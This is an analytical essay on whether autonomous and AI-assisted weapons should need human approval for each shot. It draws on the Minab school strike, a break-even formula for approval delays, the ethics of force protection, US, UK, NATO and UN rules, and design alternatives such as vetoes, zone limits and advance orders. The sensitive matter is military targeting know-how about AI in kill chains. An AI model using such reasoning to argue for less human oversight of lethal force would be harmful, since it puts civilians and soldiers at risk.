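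An analyst had noticed the change, but the note stayed in a separate intelligence tool and never reached the official database behind the strike list, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. That database carried general warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, and two said the commanders did so for "expediency". Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unchecked.

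That order made sense because a missile launcher can drive away or fire. The same reasoning supported postponing strikes on the fixed sites until someone had checked them. Surprise may have made the first hours of the war valuable to American planners, but nobody has explained why this building had to be hit then.

People did review the targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for fixed sites, based on interviews with former military officials. Military lawyers examine the standing list, and other reviewers look over each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images from different dates. It is unclear whether anyone did so here. A reviewer who saw only the old label and a recent picture of the building had little reason to object.

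The role of AI is disputed. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, and he argues that software would probably have caught the mistake, since even a simple internet search could turn up the school. He wrote less than three weeks after the strike. A later Bloomberg investigation, carried by The Straits Times, reports that the Pentagon's investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Bloomberg's report doesn't specify which software they meant or what people relied on it for.

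The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside the military's Maven targeting system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Published evidence does not show that Claude suggested the school, but it does show that AI able to read documents quickly was already part of the targeting system. Having that software was therefore not enough to catch the error. Someone has to give it current information and assign it to look for reasons not to strike. Both accounts could be true. Analysts may have left the wrong label in place, and software may have helped turn that label into a strike faster than anyone could check it. Lawfare argues that the main fault was the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

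The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon dissolved its civilian protection program before the war. The team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one, although officials later restored a few positions.

Iran, the United States and United Nations investigators describe the strike differently. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was aimed at the school building, so the building wasn't hit by a missile that missed the nearby base. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The finding doesn't establish that anyone knew the building was a school. The State Department rejected the report, and the White House attacked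 the council that commissioned it.

President Trump has accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake may have been the cause, but he doubts that any report can be conclusive. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that sources complain commanders never ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. An American official replies that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

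The death toll is also unsettled, and Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting four months after the attack. Some reports of Iranian state media's figures give 168 children and 14 adults dead, while others give 168 dead in all, most of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and Amnesty International gives the same numbers. Investigators cited by Shalev counted 157, including 123 children. The lower counts are more detailed and agree closely, so a total of just under 160 seems most likely.

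More time would have changed the result only if someone had used it to compare old and new images or find the analyst's note, which might have taken minutes. Removing human approval would have sped up the strike without correcting the label.

### The cases by cause

These incidents appear here because investigators or journalists documented them well, so they can't show how often crews fire too late or too soon, or which mistake is more common. Disasters lead to inquiries, while a correct shot taken in three seconds, or a wrong one that somebody stopped, usually leaves no public record. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes warnings easier to see than they were at the time.

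| Main cause | Cases | Would a different pace have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders missed the threat or did not act on a warning | *Sheffield*, *Stark*, Port Shuaiba | Earlier detection or readiness would have; no one was waiting for approval |
| Headquarters refused or delayed supporting fire | Ganjgal | Yes, a faster answer |
| Crew mistook a friendly or civilian aircraft for an attacker | *Vincennes*, the Tornado, *Gettysburg* | Probably, a slower decision with a second check |
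| Crew misunderstood an order or the state of the weapon | The F/A-18 in 2003, *Saratoga* | Probably, a pause to confirm |
| Wrong or outdated information about a ground target | Kabul, Minab | Only if someone used the time to look for contrary evidence |
| Cause not yet established publicly | The F-15Es over Kuwait, the F-16 near Hormuz | Unknown |

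## How are a force's own losses weighed against wrong shots?

At Ganjgal, headquarters withheld artillery partly for fear of hitting civilians, and soldiers on its own side died. In Kabul, a commander approved a strike to protect the airport, and it killed ten civilians. Waiting for approval can get the force's own people killed, and firing unchecked can kill civilians or friendly troops. Anyone who writes a weapon's firing rules has to weigh these risks without knowing how the next case will turn out.

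### What the law leaves open

The main treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Felter and Shapiro (2017) quote the relevant articles in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and choose weapons and methods that keep unintended harm to civilians low. Under the rule of proportionality, they must also call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage".

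Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, points out that the law never defines "feasible" or says how much risk soldiers must take, so the law doesn't settle whether doing "everything feasible" includes waiting ten seconds under fire. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, also find no clear legal answer on how far a state may protect its soldiers at civilians' expense. Luban argues that force protection can count as part of the military advantage but can't outweigh everything else. Otherwise, an army with better weapons could flatten any building it took fire from, and the proportionality rule would be pointless.

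Self-defense follows a separate set of orders. American rules of engagement let soldiers defend themselves without asking permission after a hostile act, such as a shot at their unit, or when they see hostile intent, meaning signs that an attack is imminent. A soldier who acts on hostile intent may know nothing about the suspected attacker except his behavior.

Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and that it often happened when troops thought they were defending themselves. Soldiers shot people who did not respond to warnings at checkpoints. Aircraft attacked people digging beside a road that military vehicles used. In July 2002, an American gunship crew responding to fire from the ground at Deh Rawud hit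 a wedding party.

A 2026 article on The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI has recommended. The legal officer gets 30 of those seconds. All the usual legal tests apply, but published Australian doctrine doesn't explain how to apply them to such a recommendation. The article suggests that units decide beforehand which strikes need a second person's agreement and how much delay to allow for it. To set that limit sensibly, a unit would need some estimate of the losses the delay would cause and the wrong shots it would prevent.

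### A break-even rule

Suppose a weapon meets a series of contacts, some hostile and some not. Whether an approval step is worth the delay depends on these quantities:

- h is the share of contacts that are hostile.
- d is the drop in the weapon's chance of winning a fight because of the delay.
- f₀ and f₁ are the shares of non-hostile contacts that the weapon fires on without a check and with one.
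- Cw and Cl are the weights the force gives to a wrong shot and to a loss of its own.

Approval pays if

(1 − h)(f₀ − f₁)Cw > h × d × Cl

The left side is the harm that the check prevents per contact, and the right side is the harm that the delay causes.

This example uses invented inputs. In the duel model, a five-second wait lowers the weapon's chance of winning by d = 0.0439, or about 4.4 percentage points, when the weapon has a 20-second detection lead and both kill rates are 0.1. The weapon fires on 10 percent of non-hostile contacts without a check and 3 percent with one.

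If 90 percent of contacts are hostile, then in 1,000 contacts the weapon fights 900 enemies and loses 39.5 more of those fights because it waits for approval. Among the 100 harmless contacts, approval reduces wrong shots from ten to three. Approval is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong shot weighs more than about 5.6 times as much as the loss of one of the force's own. If half the contacts are hostile, waiting adds 22 losses and prevents 35 wrong shots, so a wrong shot has to weigh only about 0.63 times as much as a loss. A force that gave both the same weight would want approval whenever fewer than about 61 percent of contacts were hostile.

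The next table keeps the same error rates and changes the fight.

| Situation | Drop in chance of winning | Break-even weight, 90% hostile | Break-even weight, 50% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fight (kill rates of 0.01), both can fire at once, 5-second wait | 2.4 points | 3.1 | 0.35 |
| 20-second lead (kill rates of 0.1), 5-second wait | 4.4 points | 5.6 | 0.63 |
| Both can fire at once (kill rates of 0.1), 5-second wait | 20 points | 25 | 2.8 |
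| Corridor (kill rates of 1), both can fire at once, 3-second wait | 47 points | 61 | 6.8 |

The true break-even weight in the corridor is probably higher still, because an operator can't catch many errors in three seconds.

Wrongly refused shots also add to the losses from requiring approval. If the operator refuses one correct shot in 20, and each refusal means a lost fight, the break-even weights in the 20-second-lead example roughly double, from 5.6 to 11 and from 0.63 to 1.3. No one can yet put reliable battlefield numbers into the formula, because most measurements of these errors come from computer tasks.

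Air defense in the 2003 Iraq war shows how much the mix of friendly and enemy contacts matters. Friendly flights so outnumbered Iraqi missiles that even software that was rarely wrong could have produced one false alarm for every real missile. A check that stopped 70 percent of those false alarms would have prevented 0.7 wrong shots per real missile. If the delay raised the risk of a loss by the same 4.4 percentage points, it would have caused 0.044 extra losses per real missile. Requiring approval would then be worthwhile if a wrong shot counted more than about 6 percent as much as a loss.

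A crew in danger may badly misjudge h, as *Gettysburg*'s watch did when it thought all friendly jets had landed. That is a reason to do the calculation beforehand, using records of what crews in that area have encountered.

### Courageous restraint

In Afghanistan, commanders changed how they weighed risk to their own troops against civilian deaths. General Stanley McChrystal took over ISAF, the NATO-led force there, in June 2009. In early July he issued a tactical directive ordering commanders to limit air strikes and other heavy fire against homes and places where civilians were likely to die. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, troops could bomb residential compounds only under very limited conditions. McChrystal acknowledged that this put soldiers at risk, but he thought turning the population against them would be far more dangerous.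 The policy became known as "courageous restraint", and a British general proposed a medal for it.

The directive did not take away the right of self-defense, but some soldiers felt that it had. Felter and Shapiro quote a U.S. Army Ranger officer's account of a platoon that came under fire from a two-story compound. One Ranger was seriously wounded, and the platoon's own weapons couldn't get through the thick walls. The platoon asked for a missile from a supporting Apache helicopter, but headquarters refused and told the platoon to withdraw. A British soldier in Helmand agreed that too many civilians had died, but complained that his men could not shoot back.

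The Rangers' problem was a refusal, which faster approval would not have fixed. Refusals sometimes went further than McChrystal intended. *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (Kolenda, 2016) explains that some commanders had added their own restrictions. In August 2010, McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, issued a new directive that barred subordinate commanders from tightening the rules without his approval, according to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive*. The directive also explicitly freed troops to defend themselves, while keeping limits on air power and heavy artillery, according to Stars and Stripes' *New clarified rules issued for Afghan fight*.

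Felter and Shapiro calculate that ISAF forces killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per combat incident before the 2009 directive and 0.02 afterward. The decline began in late May, several weeks before McChrystal signed the directive, so the written rules can't explain all of it. Commanders had already begun to stress the problem of civilian casualties after a deadly incident at Bala Balouk that month. The limits on firepower also protected Taliban fighters, who caused most civilian deaths. Felter and Shapiro think this probably contributed to the rise in total civilian deaths that year. The break-even rule doesn't count the people whom a surviving enemy goes on to kill.

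It is harder to tell whether restraint led to more soldiers' deaths. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found "no apparent" increase in friendly casualties but gave no figures. Kolenda, who advised three ISAF commanders, reports that the death rate of troops in ground fights was 7 percent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive of this kind was issued. But that comparison leaves out the period when McChrystal's version was in force, and deaths spiked in 2009. Kolenda thinks this was most likely because newly arrived American units were fighting their way into Taliban strongholds.

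He also reports that American deaths in ground fights, per soldier deployed, fell 22 percent from 2010 to 2012. But Petraeus had lifted some of the restrictions in 2010, so a critic could argue that looser rules caused the decline. Petraeus also tightened one rule, requiring troops to make sure no civilians were present before an air or artillery strike, except in self-defense. The figures make a large, lasting increase in troop deaths unlikely, but some soldiers may still have died because of the restrictions in 2009 and 2010.

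*Protecting Civilians in Gaza* (2023), from CNA, an American research organization unrelated to the think tank CNAS, goes further. It calls it a myth that protecting civilians conflicts with protecting one's own forces, and notes that many of the thousands of incidents CNA analyzed involved misidentification. This is true of some measures. A long-range sight that shows whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel lowers f₀ without a wait for approval, and a flare that warns a driver gives soldiers more time to judge him. But the Rangers outside the compound already knew that someone inside was shooting at them, so a better sight would not have resolved their conflict with headquarters.

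### Do wrong shots lead to more attacks?

A wrong shot can also increase a force's own losses later, if it leads people to join the enemy or stop helping the troops. Felter and Shapiro studied this with Luke Condra, Radha Iyengar and other colleagues, using detailed military records of civilian deaths and of the attacks that followed.

In Iraq, researchers found that the median incident in which Coalition forces killed civilians led to about two additional insurgent attacks in an average district over the next two weeks. It also led to about 1.6 fewer tips to Coalition forces across a province in the following week. In Afghanistan, an ISAF team found in April 2010 that attacks on the coalition stayed higher for 14 weeks after its forces killed civilians. Attacks also rose after the Taliban killed civilians, but by much less.

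These studies compare places and times because no one could run an experiment. Heavy fighting kills civilians and also tends to bring more fighting, which could create a false link between civilian deaths and later fighting. The data on tips help with this problem. Shaver and Shapiro (2016) found in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* that tips in Iraq fell after Coalition forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. If heavy fighting alone were responsible, tips should have moved in the same direction in both cases.

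One U.S. Marine battalion seems to have benefited from holding its fire. In January 2010, a crowd in Helmand's Garmsir district threw rocks and bricks at the marines after a false rumor that Americans had defaced a Koran. Several marines suffered concussions. Their rules of engagement allowed them to use force, but none did. In the following months, the battalion was among the most successful in Afghanistan at finding roadside bombs, largely because residents told the marines where the bombs were. One case can't prove that restraint caused this success, but the battalion's commanders thought good relations with residents were their best protection.

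Retaliation for a wrong shot does short-term military harm, but too little to justify most approval delays by itself. In the example with 90 percent hostile contacts, waiting was justified only if a wrong shot counted at least as much as 5.6 own losses. If the two additional attacks seen in Iraq were the only reason to avoid a wrong shot, each would have to kill nearly three soldiers, far more than a typical attack did. With half the contacts hostile, each would have to kill an average of 0.3 soldiers. Lost tips and the longer-term effects in Afghanistan add to the harm, though nobody has converted those into soldiers' lives.

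Felter and Shapiro expect a smaller military benefit from limiting civilian casualties in wars between states, where armies depend less on help from residents. War on the Rocks' *Counter-Terrorism Hangover or Legal Obligation?* describes critics who fear that habits from Afghanistan would make soldiers hesitate in such a war and get them killed. The article replies that large battles in crowded cities put even more civilians in danger. Both points can be true. Retaliation may matter less in such a war, but the legal duties to civilians and the moral value of their lives remain.

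### How much risk should soldiers accept?

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, discusses Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although Germans could have come out shooting. He gave up the first shot to avoid killing a family. Walzer thinks people should expect this of soldiers, not regard it as heroism. In his view, soldiers must both aim only at the enemy and take steps to spare civilians, even when doing so puts them in danger.

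The philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argue for limits on the risks soldiers must take to protect civilians. According to Luban's summary of their 2005 article, soldiers must take risks for their own state's civilians and for people under its "effective control", such as those in occupied territory, but the soldiers' own safety comes before that of other civilians. Kasher and Yadlin reason that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state owes him a justification for endangering his life.

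Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit answered with imagined cases. In each, Hezbollah has captured an Israeli kibbutz and the army has to retake it. The hostages are Israelis in one case, American supporters of Israel in another, and foreign protesters who oppose Israeli policy in a third. In the last, the residents have fled and Hezbollah has brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields. Margalit and Walzer argue that soldiers should accept the same risks in every case, because the people in danger are equally innocent.

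Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that the kibbutz cases were a straw man, since a kibbutz is in Israeli territory. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army with effective control of a place wouldn't need to attack it. Luban thinks Margalit and Walzer won this exchange, and he seems right.

The disagreement about warnings bears more directly on approval delays. Kasher and Yadlin accept that an army should take on burdens to spare civilians, and they cite more than 150,000 warning calls that Israel made during its 2008–09 operation in Gaza. But they say these burdens need not endanger soldiers. Margalit and Walzer reply that some people never leave after a warning, because they are old, sick or caring for someone who is. An army therefore has to find out who is still there, which usually puts soldiers at risk. A check before firing is also an attempt to find out who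 is there, and the soldiers who wait for its result bear the risk.

Neither Kasher and Yadlin nor Margalit and Walzer assign weights, but their positions can be expressed that way. If Kasher and Yadlin's ranking is strict, no number of foreign civilians spared would justify any extra danger to a soldier outside the areas his state controls. If it means only that a soldier counts for somewhat more than a foreign civilian, a check is still worthwhile in the example where half the contacts are hostile, because a wrong shot needs to count for only 0.63 times as much as an own loss. Margalit and Walzer reject any difference based on nationality, but they don't say how many soldiers' lives a civilian's is worth. Equal weights would not justify the delay when 90 percent of contacts are hostile.

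This dispute does not apply when the wrong target is a friendly aircraft or patrol. The people hit are the force's own, so even someone who puts soldiers first would count the wrong shot as a loss to the force.

Luban finds it more sensible to judge the officer who writes the rules of engagement than the soldier under fire, who naturally prefers his own life. The officer is calmer and isn't choosing between himself and a stranger. He can decide before the fight how to weigh the force's own losses against wrong shots, but he should know how the delay affects the people who have to wait.

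### When the weapon has no crew

When a force loses an uncrewed vehicle in a duel, it loses a machine, such as a ground robot that might cost $100,000. With 90 percent hostile contacts and a 20-second lead, waiting for approval loses 39.5 more robots per 1,000 contacts and prevents seven wrong shots, at about $560,000 each. If each lost vehicle had carried four soldiers and all of them had died, about 23 soldiers would have died for each wrong shot prevented. The absence of a crew is therefore a strong reason to let a vehicle wait.

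It also weakens the case for firing on suspicion. Soldiers are allowed to act on hostile intent because waiting for a hostile act could kill them. A force can order a robot to let the other side shoot first, or to call out a warning at the cellar door as Richards did, and accept that it will sometimes lose the robot. Luban describes a choice between sending soldiers into a house and destroying it from a distance, but a force with a robot could send that in instead.

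This works less well in very fast fights. In the corridor example, waiting means losing 61 more robots, worth about $6 million, for each wrong shot prevented. A robot that nearly always loses also can't clear the house, so soldiers might have to go in after it.

An uncrewed weapon loses this advantage if it is guarding people. A Phalanx gun has no one inside it, but a missile that gets past it can kill dozens of sailors, as the two that hit *Stark* did. The losses should therefore include everything the enemy can destroy once the weapon has failed. If each drone that gets past a turret kills four people on average, waiting leads to as many deaths as it would if every turret had a crew of four. The same applies to a robot covering an infantry squad as the squad crosses a street.

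Cheap robots may also lead to more encounters with civilians. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots*, a 2018 opinion article generally favorable to autonomous weapons, accepts that commanders might be tempted to send such weapons on missions deeper in enemy territory, which would shift risk onto civilians. In the example, a robot with a check fires on 3 percent of harmless contacts, and a crewed vehicle without one fires on 10 percent. If the robots meet more than about 3.3 times as many harmless contacts as the crewed vehicles do, they will fire more wrong shots in total.

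Quillette also cites a 2016 poll by Michael Horowitz in which Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect U.S. forces. But a remote-controlled robot keeps its operator out of the line of fire just as well as one that fires without human approval.

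## What do the rules require, and what can replace approval of each shot?

American, British and NATO rules call for human judgment or involvement somewhere in the kill chain, but they do not require a person to approve every shot. A force may therefore choose a form of control that takes less time during a fight, such as a veto or a limit on where a weapon may fire.

### The American directive

The United States issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording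 was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's surroundings. A captain who turns on an automatic gun an hour before it fires may therefore have exercised enough judgment to comply.

Other requirements are more definite. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask its operator for more input. Crews need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and testers have to try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. The directive also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still doing the mission, so it doesn't require avoiding all risk by never firing. This is the same trade-off as in the break-even rule, but the directive doesn't put numbers on it.

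Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Four kinds of weapon don't need it:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, if they select only objects as targets
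- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit to objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects

The turret at the fuel depot probably qualifies under the second exemption, as long as people work there, a supervisor can stop it and it shoots only at drones. If a commander put the same turret on a truck and sent it to hunt the soldiers who launch the drones, the turret would need the full review. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no known official statements that it hasn't.

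Weapons programs may not follow the Pentagon's guidance closely. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo that isn't binding. But a directive that relies on testing, training and monitoring depends on the staff who do that work, and the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

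### What changed in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The deadline passed on September 3, and no updated version was publicly known in early December, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide. It may already be out of date, because the Pentagon also approved a new targeting doctrine that year without announcing it.

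The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers". It also says AI systems should be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system whose supervisor has a veto would meet that definition.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed schedule for revision. It recommends that the update treat a whole kill chain as a weapon system. Otherwise, one program could find a target, a second could assign a gun to it and a third could fire the gun, all without a human decision, and none of the three would count as an autonomous weapon.

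A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rushed update. He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing them. The country where this happened might then restrict American bases or flights. In that case, a wrong shot could do much more military damage than the retaliatory attacks that researchers counted in Iraq.

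Bloomberg reviewed the unannounced doctrine, which dates from April, and The Straits Times published the report as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes a move from today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This repeats the competitive argument, and Bloomberg's account mentions no test results or loss figures to support it.

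The same doctrine warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and needs unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine doesn't provide them. It holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever software they use. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting also warns that automation can't replace human thinking.

Asked about the changes, a Pentagon official said a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The meaning of this statement depends on which decisions count as critical. It can't cover every shot, since Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis all have automatic modes.

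Congress may turn some of this policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require weapons to allow supervision, intervention and a return to manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. Those records could eventually supply the error rates needed for the break-even rule. The draft would forbid AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not require human approval of each shot for other weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

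The bill was not yet law in mid-November. Congress still had to negotiate and pass it in the weeks before Democrats take over both chambers, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone programs. The command is scheduled to begin operations on October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress has to authorize the command, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts that it will do so in this year's bill.

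### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

In 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence committed to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. According to press reports, the ministry has been reviewing its position in 2026. Under the 2022 wording, Al Carns is right that the government could remove the human when necessary, provided someone has set suitable limits first.

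In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI, including lawfulness, clear human responsibility and the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not mention approving individual shots, and each member still writes its own rules of engagement.

The United Nations secretary-general has called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group in Geneva that its draft text was a good enough basis to start negotiating a treaty. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggested limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. The agreement 128 states reached a year later is non-binding, so it does not require any government to keep a human in the loop. The law of armed conflict still applies to every attack.

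### A veto instead of an approval

In the simplest version of a veto, the weapon fires as soon as it is ready, which removes the approval delay. The supervisor must notice any mistake while the weapon is still tracking and aiming.

Designers can replace approval with a countdown. The depot's turret might mark a quadcopter on the screen, wait five seconds and then fire if nobody has pressed "stop". This delays the shot as long as a five-second approval would, but the delay can't grow if the operator is distracted. A turret that needs approval would wait 30 seconds if the operator were distracted for that long.

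When a supervisor can only veto, silence may mean that nobody looked. In the drone-labeling experiment, people with only a veto corrected the fewest wrong labels, and the watch officer in *Gettysburg*'s carrier group needed almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the policy group whose five-second proposal was used in the duel calculations, thinks such supervision usually becomes a rubber stamp in fast combat. That sounds right for a crew facing 20 fast tracks, but it is probably too sweeping for a quiet night at the depot, with one drone on the screen and two minutes to look at it.

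Another problem is that jamming can leave a supervised weapon unsupervised. Designers can make the weapon hold fire whenever it loses contact with its supervisor, but then an enemy can disarm it with a jammer. After losing contact, a warship alone at sea should probably keep firing at incoming missiles, while a turret beside a town should probably stop.

A veto is more useful when it still works after launch. If an interceptor flies for 30 seconds and can receive an abort order, its supervisor has 30 more seconds to catch a mistake without delaying the shot. A supervisor cannot stop a bullet once it is fired, or most small drones once they are in their final dive.

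### Rules that change with place and threat

A commander can also limit automatic fire to certain places and kinds of threat. The depot's turret might fire without approval at anything that comes in low over the minefield to the east, but need approval to fire to the west, where friendly units fly their own drones. The approval delay then remains only in the west. The weapons control status can vary in the same way, with "free" over the minefield and "tight" elsewhere.

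Speed and height can also serve as limits. A ship's system could fire automatically only at objects flying faster than 250 meters per second and less than 50 meters above the water, where no airliner should be. This rule would have kept an automatic system from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, whose altitude Aegis had recorded correctly. It would also keep the system from firing automatically at missiles diving from high altitude, so the crew would need a separate procedure for them.

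These rules fail when the setting no longer fits the facts. If *Gettysburg*'s crew had set the ship to fire automatically because they believed all friendly jets had landed, that mistake would have been built into the setting. Crews can also misunderstand what a setting does, as the Patriot launch that killed an American pilot in 2003 shows. A damaged aircraft may also stray into a zone where everything is supposed to be hostile.

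An expiry time helps with some of this. If automatic mode lapses after an hour unless an officer renews it, someone has to ask regularly whether friendly aircraft are nearby. But if a raid arrives just after the mode has lapsed, the crew must approve each shot again.

### Limits on area, time and type of target

A commander can decide in advance where a weapon that searches for its own targets may look, for how long and for what. After launch, the weapon can attack without waiting for approval. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters this way. Limiting it to these targets lowers the risk of hitting civilian objects by mistake, since few civilians own anything that resembles an air-defense radar.

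Under the American directive, a weapon programmed to attack "any radar of this type" counts as autonomous, because a type is not a specific target group. It therefore normally needs the senior review, even if its owners define the search area carefully.

A longer search puts civilians at more risk because more of them can move into the area. Suppose a drone searches a stretch of countryside for an enemy rocket launcher and mistakes 5 percent of civilian trucks for one. Four civilian trucks are there at the start and six more arrive each hour. If no launcher turns up, the drone has a 26 percent chance of attacking a civilian truck within 20 minutes and a 68 percent chance within three hours. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the drone encounters 6 trucks in the shorter search and 22 in the longer one.

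The limits also depend on equipment that an enemy will attack. A drone that has lost satellite navigation may not detect that it has left its area. A small search area also doesn't protect civilians who are inside it, as they were at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia.

An enemy can exploit a narrow target description by building cheap decoys that match it or by parking a real target beside a hospital. A person who checks each target might notice the hospital. The weapon might detect it too, but only if someone has included hospitals in its instructions.

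### One approval for several targets

When a person approves a group of targets at once, a human still decides which particular enemies to attack, but many shots require only one wait for approval. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones in an operation it called Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could correct their flight and finish the attack after losing their signal. Parked aircraft suit this method because they are unlikely to move between the approval and the strike.

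An approval to attack a group of tanks goes out of date as the tanks move. At 30 kilometers an hour, a tank can be anywhere within one kilometer of its starting point after two minutes, an area of about three square kilometers. After 20 minutes it can be anywhere within ten kilometers, an area of more than 300 square kilometers. A swarm that searches all of that area is no longer attacking the formation the commander saw. Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the attack is responsible if the swarm then attacks unlawfully.

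An approval could carry its own limits, for example five minutes, two kilometers and eight vehicles. If the swarm can't find eight tanks within those limits, it returns or requests a new approval. This means some real tanks won't be attacked, and enemy jamming may block the request. The drones should then abandon the attack, but a commander under pressure may be reluctant to program them that way.

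### Orders written in advance

Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on military autonomy, proposes "advance control directives" in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write down which treatments they would accept if they later become unable to decide. In Devitt's version, a commander decides beforehand what an autonomous weapon may do and under which conditions, takes responsibility for that decision, and lets the weapon carry it out faster than any person could. The method could also work for very slow missions, such as weeks of waiting on the seabed, when no operator could stay alert.

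At the depot, the order might allow the turret to fire between dusk and dawn at any drone within 800 meters that is descending toward the tanks, unless the neighboring unit has announced a flight. The officer can spend a day on the order, ask a lawyer and test the wording against past incidents. During the attack, the turret checks the conditions in a fraction of a second.

An advance order with conditions can capture more of the commander's reasoning than a simple area limit can. It also requires more of the sensors, because the weapon has to detect whether the conditions hold. A condition such as "unless civilians are present" protects nobody if the turret can't recognize civilians.

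People who write advance orders can't foresee every situation, which was also Emil Michael's complaint about Anthropic's case-by-case exceptions. A medical helicopter without lights, or a drone carrying a surrender message, may meet every condition for shooting it down. The safest advance orders cover short periods and familiar threats, and they require the weapon to hold fire when something doesn't fit the expected pattern.

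### Defending while a person decides

Another approach is to keep human approval but make the wait for it less dangerous. A machine can release chaff, jam a drone's radio, lay smoke or turn the ship without killing anyone, so it can do these things immediately while an officer decides whether to take the lethal shot. The American directive allows for this by not requiring senior review of non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against objects.

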